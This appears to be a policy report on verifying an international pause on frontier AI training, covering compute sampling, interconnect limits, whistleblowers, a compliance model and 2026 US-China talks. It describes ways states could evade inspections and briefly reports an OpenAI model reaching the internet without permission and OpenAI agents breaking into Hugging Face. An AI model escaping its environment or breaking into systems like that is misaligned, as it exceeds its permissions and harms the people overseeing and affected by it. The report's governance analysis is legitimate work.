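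A cheating owner could connect chips with a hidden cable that bypassed the taps, so inspectors would have to examine the wiring and keep watching it. The owner could also exaggerate how much computing the permitted work needed. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed but the owner claimed 35%, an eighth of the computing would be missing from the records. Inspectors could detect this with power meters and repeated runs in the neutral data centre, but only if they knew how efficiently the work should run.

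CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes capabilities and safety testing in its definition of AI verification. A treaty based on safety audits would also need a way to check that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. Confidential computing could confirm that the two models are identical, but not that the test measured the right danger.

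### How many records to check

Inspectors do not need to repeat all of a data centre's work. Suppose its owner keeps a record of every block of computing, each covering the same amount, and 1% of the records are false. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This holds whether the owner has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million, which makes sampling attractive at large sites.

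A large site can hide a banned training run in a small share of its records. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 0.8% of the records, and 300 random checks would find it 91% of the time. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 0.08%, and the same number of checks would find it 21% of the time. Inspectors would need about 3,800 checks for a 95% chance of finding the smaller run.

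The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they spotted only half, the chance of catching an owner who had falsified 1% of records would drop from 95% to 78%. Repeating a piece of AI work does not always give the same numbers, because chips may add and round them in a different order. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and an owner who was cheating would try to stay within that margin.

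Finally, the owner must commit to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. Otherwise the owner could hide violations by altering only those 300.

### Telling ordinary use from training

A treaty that lets people keep using existing models has to distinguish that use from training, although both may run on the same chips. One way is to restrict the connections between chips, since training can involve moving much more data than use does. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on many chips may require combining an adjustment for every parameter at each step, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per adjustment. By comparison, a page of text written for a customer takes up a few kilobytes.

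Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could then run trained models efficiently but could not easily be combined for one large training run. This is among the least intrusive checks because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

Slow connections between groups of chips would not be enough to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without sending any data outside the group. It could pass the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 23 days. Inspectors would have to make the groups smaller or also check what the chips are computing.

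Newer training methods also make the distinction less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to favour the successful attempts. Producing the attempts can use much of the computing and looks much like answering customers' queries. A company could do this part openly and make the adjustments on a smaller hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues claim only that the difference in connections holds for the algorithms of 2025.

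### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train large models at one site or a few sites because the chips exchange so much data. Methods that exchange data less often let distant sites train a model together. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft.

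The draft forbids owners from linking clusters that are small enough to escape registration. If a government secretly linked 100 of them, each with 16 H100s, the 1,600 chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, or in 36 days if the distance between sites halved their efficiency. The chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. Each site would use at most about 22 kilowatts, so satellites and electricity records would not reveal it.

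Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that splitting training across data centres will lose very little efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart conclude much the same, using the example of sites with 5,000 chips. Inspectors would have to look for suspicious purchases, unexplained internet traffic between sites or people willing to talk. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and training methods that need less traffic make it look more ordinary.

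A government with chips in reserve would probably prefer one well-hidden site, which needs fewer people and wastes less computing. Spreading the work across several sites is more useful to a group that can buy chips only in small lots. Treaty drafters could respond by lowering the size at which owners must register, but inspectors would then have far more owners to check.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

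The people who buy the chips, install the cooling and write the training code can reveal violations that inspecting the machines might miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the verification methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology.

If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87% when 200 people know and 26% when 30 do. A ruthless government would lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the first senior scientist to expose it, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not defect until 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force.

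A treaty could protect informants with secure reporting channels and asylum abroad. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their accounts. Lie detectors would be a poor addition. Baker and colleagues mention that better ones might be possible but warn that governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and breaking into networks. Interception and hacking are harder against a training cluster, because its most distinctive traffic stays inside the building and its owner can disconnect it from the internet. The evidence agencies collect is also hard to use in public, because a government may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message, but other countries have to take its accusation on trust if it doesn't.

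### Research on paper and models already released

Inspectors could learn little about research from tracking chips, because scientists could test a more efficient training method in experiments small enough to be legal. Besides interviews, MIRI's draft would rely on records of where former AI researchers work and on American and Chinese auditors inside organisations working close to the banned subjects. It also proposes well-paid alternative jobs for researchers, citing a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

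The draft's list of approved training methods would give inspectors one more clue, because an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would suggest that someone had done banned research. But a secret project would not show inspectors its code, so the research ban is much harder to verify than the limit on training. The ban's main effect may be to discourage law-abiding researchers and stop open publication.

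No inspector could recall models that people have already downloaded. Governments could still protect unreleased models by keeping them in closely guarded data centres. For released models, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the idea of hardware licences that detect unauthorised code when someone runs a model. Such licences would work only on chips designed or adapted for them. Harack and colleagues point out that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and millions of people own gaming computers.

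This matters more as released models improve. If one could do AI research, a government could use it for that on chips that seemed to inspectors to be only answering questions.

### Readiness and cost

| Method | When it could be ready | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras and seals | Now, according to Scher and Thiergart | Countries must let inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Now or soon, according to Baker and colleagues | Loyal or frightened staff |
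| Taps and sensors outside the chip | Possibly several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
| FlexHEGs on existing chips | Two to three years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Technicians must reach every chip |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five years to develop, according to Scher and colleagues, plus time to replace old chips | Each side must trust the other's designs |

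Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025. They measure time from the start of serious work, so they do not predict the year in which the methods will exist.

The studies agree on what is missing but differ on how soon engineers could build it. Harack and colleagues say that countries could not verify rules on data centres today but could after at most five years of serious effort. They are most hopeful about devices outside the chip. Baker and colleagues also found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they warn that states could probably get around both chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. They considered projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their cautious optimism does not apply to a limit that 16 chips could break.

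Koopmanschap and Barten sound more confident about declared chips because their approach would let inspectors switch off anything they cannot verify. They do not consider whether governments would agree to that. Technically, their approach could start before the better methods are ready.

The cost is even less certain. Harack and colleagues do not settle what it would take to install network taps on a large scale. The neutral data centres would also need their own chips. Repeating 1% of the work done by today's 20 million frontier chips would take roughly 200,000 chips, which would have cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. That is small compared with total investment in AI, and owners could lose far more money from chips left idle.

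A treaty that took effect in 2027 would have to rely at first on foreign inspectors inside data centres and on switching off many chips. Companies and armed forces would accept automatic checks more readily, but these checks would need several years of work. Governments could start that work before they agreed on a treaty.

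## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

Even if engineers find a way to verify compliance, governments may refuse a treaty. A government will keep to limits on AI only if it expects to do better by complying than by cheating, and that depends largely on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither proposed a limit on training.

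### A simple model of compliance

The model below is only illustrative. Let C be the value to a state of complying with a treaty, D the value of cheating unseen, S the value of cheating and getting caught, and q the chance that inspectors detect the cheating. The state complies if

C ≥ (1 − q)D + qS

so the chance of detection must be at least

q = (D − C) ÷ (D − S)

Suppose complying is worth 5 and getting caught is worth 0. A secret project that succeeds gives the state a superintelligence it controls, worth 10. But the state's leaders believe there is a probability p that the system will cause a catastrophe, which they value at −20. Cheating unseen is then worth

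D = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Leaders who see no danger value cheating at 10, so inspectors need a 50% chance of catching them to deter it. If leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the value of cheating falls to 7 and the required chance of detection falls to 29%. At a 17% risk, cheating is worth no more to them than complying, so the treaty needs no inspectors.

Better verification can therefore make up for weaker belief in the danger, and vice versa. In this example, persuading a leader that the risk is 10% rather than zero does as much for a treaty as raising the chance of detection from 29% to 50%. Checking 300 random records at a site with 100,000 H100s would find a training run at MIRI's limit 21% of the time, which would deter only leaders who put the risk at about 12% or more.

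Even certain detection will not deter a state that does better by getting caught than by complying (S is greater than C). This could easily be true of the United States or China, since other countries would struggle to punish either.

### Why the real requirement is probably higher

The basic model assumes that the other side complies. If a leader instead thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is secretly building superintelligence, and values being left behind at −10, complying is worth 2 instead of 5. If cheating is worth as much as before, the chance of detection needed to deter it at a 10% risk of catastrophe rises from 29% to 71%.

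Leaders may also care less about a catastrophe than the public does, perhaps because they expect it to happen after they leave office. The last row of the table shows a leader who values catastrophe at −5 instead of −20.

| Required chance of detection | p = 0 | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 17% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 50% | 41% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% chance that the rival is cheating | 80% | 76% | 71% | 59% | 0 |
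| Leader who discounts catastrophe | 50% | 46% | 41% | 33% | 9% |

Even if a government wants to comply with a treaty, a company on its territory may not. Its owners would collect much of the profit from a breakthrough, while everyone would share the danger. A company could also break the rules by accident, as OpenAI did in September when one of its models reached the internet without permission.

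The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Inspections would have to be strict enough to deter the less worried government, and each would have to guess what the other really believed. Campaigners can try to change American beliefs by lobbying Congress, but China has no competitive national elections, so voters cannot put the same pressure on Xi Jinping. Chinese leaders would have to hear the argument from their own scientists and officials, or from foreign governments.

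### The agreements in Beijing and Washington

The current talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments' accounts of the summit used the phrase "strategic stability" to mean different things. Such ambiguity helps leaders announce a success, but inspectors could not enforce a treaty that the parties read differently.

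Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), states that the two sides would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither text commits either country to limit its own AI development.

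The published texts do not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty. But unlike the hotline, the treaty required both sides to give something up.

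The US and Chinese governments do not use the same name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Because the US term "super intelligence" now covers all AI, a treaty against superintelligence would need a different word or a careful definition.

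Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. But the day after the summit ended, Trump said that China wanted to "stop our progress" because America was far ahead, and that he did not want to integrate the two countries' work on AI, according to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*.

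### The Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a treaty based on safety audits, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what a test result meant. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

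Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

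The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. China continues to reject three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Chinese officials could similarly argue that China should not accept limits on AI until it has caught up.

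Bessent announced the talks' most specific result on American television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what counts as a "major" operation, or whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

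Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to cover much more, but the older one was published. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. A promise to keep humans involved would be hardest to honor under that pressure. Such a promise also has little to do with a pause, since both countries could keep training more capable models.

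Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi will attend. The summit is unlikely to produce an AI treaty. Its main themes, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026), are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

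### Chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Renting chips had given Chinese developers a way around the ban on buying them. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States.

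The chip rules strained a 2025 truce under which the United States held off new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that American officials had complained about slow deliveries of rare earths, while Beijing threatened countermeasures against the rules. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments cannot settle a dispute about shipments, which customs officers can count, they will find it much harder to settle one about computations inside guarded data centres.

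Chip controls could help a treaty by giving the United States something to offer. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are out of date, and a deal could include earlier sales. The controls may also limit how quickly China could build a rival system if it broke the agreement.

But export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, as they tried to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that further curbs would only speed up self-sufficiency. Every new Chinese chip factory would make it harder to track the world's chip supply without Beijing's help.

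### What the two governments say they want

Trump opposes global rules on AI. According to VOA, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the APEC summit, though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

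A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks with China while keeping its technological advantage. That would explain how the administration can welcome an incident channel and tighten chip controls in the same month.

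Trump's objection to "globalist" rules does not rule out a deal between two countries. MIRI's draft treaty, which gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything, might suit him better than a UN agency. He would still have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres and limits on the companies he wants to win. His statements in 2026 suggest no interest in either.

China speaks much more favorably about international rules. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its updated AI safety framework, China's internet regulator also warns of the need to watch for AI advancing beyond human control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

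But coordination does not mean slowing AI development. In September, when Amodei and other company heads called for slower progress, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. Gao is an adviser and does not speak for Xi, but his view matches the ministry's.

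Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was probably right that China agreed with him about a pause, since both governments currently reject one.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

The argument that a pause would put China ahead has two versions, and campaigners can answer one much better than the other.

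If the United States paused alone for long enough, it would lose its lead over China. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their current pace. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the lead would shrink to about six and a half months. A one-year pause would leave China four months ahead. These figures are invented, and the real loss might be smaller because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and learn partly from American models.

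People who hold this view disagree about what the lead is for. Trump mainly talks about winning. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead to defend against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. Amodei supports slower development but does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. His position allows a short delay as long as the lead is longer than the delay, which is also why he supports restricting Chinese access to chips.

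Most pause campaigners concede that China would gain if the United States paused alone, and they want China to stop at the same time. Another objection is that China would gain even from a joint pause. It might cheat. It could also catch up legally, because Chinese companies could train models up to the treaty's limit while American companies, already at the limit, waited. When the pause ended, the two countries would start roughly level.

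This is a real loss for the United States, but its size depends on the treaty's terms and on whether superintelligence can be controlled. If the treaty also limited chip production, as MIRI's would, the country that started with more chips would keep much of its advantage for a restart. If no one could control superintelligence, as De Simone tells congressional offices, being eight months closer to it has no value. The loss is greatest for an official who thinks superintelligence is controllable and that a Chinese one would probably be hostile. That official would want strict verification and an American lead in chips before agreeing to anything.

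Officials in each country suspect that a slowdown is meant to help the other. Trump thinks China wants to stop American progress. China's state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion has some basis, since Amodei does want to restrict China's access to technology. But if China does want to stop American progress, Trump has less reason to think that Beijing would refuse a mutual halt. China's public statements give little sign that it wants one.

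### The United Nations, the Council of Europe and AI summits

Every state has a voice at the United Nations, but the UN's AI bodies have no power over companies or governments. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 so that governments and others could exchange good practice. A separate scientific panel, whose co-chairs include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the risks and benefits of AI. UN News (2026) reports that before the Dialogue's first meeting in July 2026, co-chairs of the panel and the Dialogue discussed the need for universally accepted safeguards.

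That meeting ended with observations by its co-chairs, which the United Nations describes as "not a negotiated outcome document", so governments did not have to endorse them. The scientific panel may matter more in the long run. In the compliance model, governments that trusted the same assessment of the danger would need less inspection, and Chinese officials may trust a UN panel more than an American campaign group.

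The General Assembly can open a treaty for signature, as it did with the nuclear weapons ban, but such a treaty binds only the countries that join. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. It could in theory prohibit large training runs, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council would be more useful for extending a US–China agreement to other countries than for forcing either country to stop.

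The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. The treaty requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each government makes that decision itself.

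In its present form, the convention could not bring about a pause. It does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and largely leaves out research on systems not yet in use. Each government can also choose how to apply it to private companies. China took no part in the negotiations.

International AI summits have produced only voluntary promises. The most relevant came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a level that each company chose for itself. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's general declaration, which China signed.

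| Route | Whom it can bind | Main obstacle to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | Both countries, and their companies through national law | Neither government has proposed one |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Nobody | They can only discuss and advise |
| UN Security Council | All UN members | American and Chinese vetoes |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Covers little military work or early research |
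| AI summits | Nobody | All promises are voluntary |
| Middle-power coalition | Its members and companies on their territory | Most frontier AI development happens elsewhere |

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries that are not building frontier AI could begin negotiating without the United States and China. Sobel wants Britain to lead a global ban, and the landmine treaty shows that willing countries can negotiate quickly if they do not wait for the main military powers.

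The coalition would have more influence over AI than the small countries that banned landmines had over the American army. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, they could withhold the chipmaking machines and memory that companies breaking the limits depend on. The European Union already requires developers that offer models there to assess and reduce serious risks if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also make access to its market conditional on proof of compliance with a treaty.

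Taiwan would be the most valuable member because of its chip factories, but it depends on American support against China and would be very unlikely to cut off American companies. South Korea and many European countries also rely on the United States for defence. The United States could threaten tariffs or withdraw its support, and China could withhold the minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need.

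An embargo would also take years to work. American companies already own millions of advanced chips, so cutting off new supplies would slow the growth of AI without stopping it. If the embargo hurt one power more than the other, the less affected one might move ahead.

A coalition of other states is therefore more likely to prepare for a treaty than to substitute for one. Its members could agree on a text, test inspections in their own data centres and train inspectors, so that the United States and China could act faster if they changed their minds. They could also refuse to host companies trying to escape the rules, which would matter in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where foreign developers rent chips.

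China is also seeking partners among these countries. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Governments that want Chinese technology and investment may hesitate to join a coalition that Beijing opposes.

### The cases for and against an agreement

MIRI's researchers think an agreement is possible because the United States and China would share the danger and could check each other's compliance. Sanders hopes Trump will follow Reagan's example and negotiate. A 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also calls the long-term prospects for AI cooperation between the two countries "promising", although cooperation could mean much less than a pause.

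Several facts favor an agreement. Only the United States and China have to agree at first, and their leaders have met three times in 2026. Both leaders say in public that humans must stay in control. Inspectors could start with visits and cameras, and the chip supply is still concentrated enough to track. A serious accident could also change leaders' beliefs faster than years of lobbying. In the compliance model, a fairly small change in belief greatly changes how much verification a treaty needs.

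Kratsios and Gao oppose restraints that would satisfy the campaigns. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative analysis of the May summit, predicts that future talks will limit risks without resolving the main conflicts between the two countries. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, considers farm trade easier to advance than AI and chip controls. The sceptics' best evidence is that, after three summits, the two governments had agreed only to talk and to report accidents. Each also has a reason to refuse a freeze, because the United States believes it is winning and China wants to catch up.

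The sceptics of a binding halt within the next year or two have the better case. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", so he presumably puts p close to zero, and a treaty would then need the most verification when the methods are least ready. The Hugging Face attack did not change either government's position, which suggests that a much worse event might be necessary. Such an event could also push the two countries apart if each blamed the other or decided it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

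The case for smaller agreements is stronger because the United States and China would both gain from preventing misunderstandings, and neither would have to slow AI development. They could define the incidents they will report, publish the understanding on military AI and compare safety tests. The next step towards a treaty would be to notify each other of large training runs. This would reveal some commercial and military plans, so a government's willingness to do it would be better evidence of support for limits than another statement about human control.
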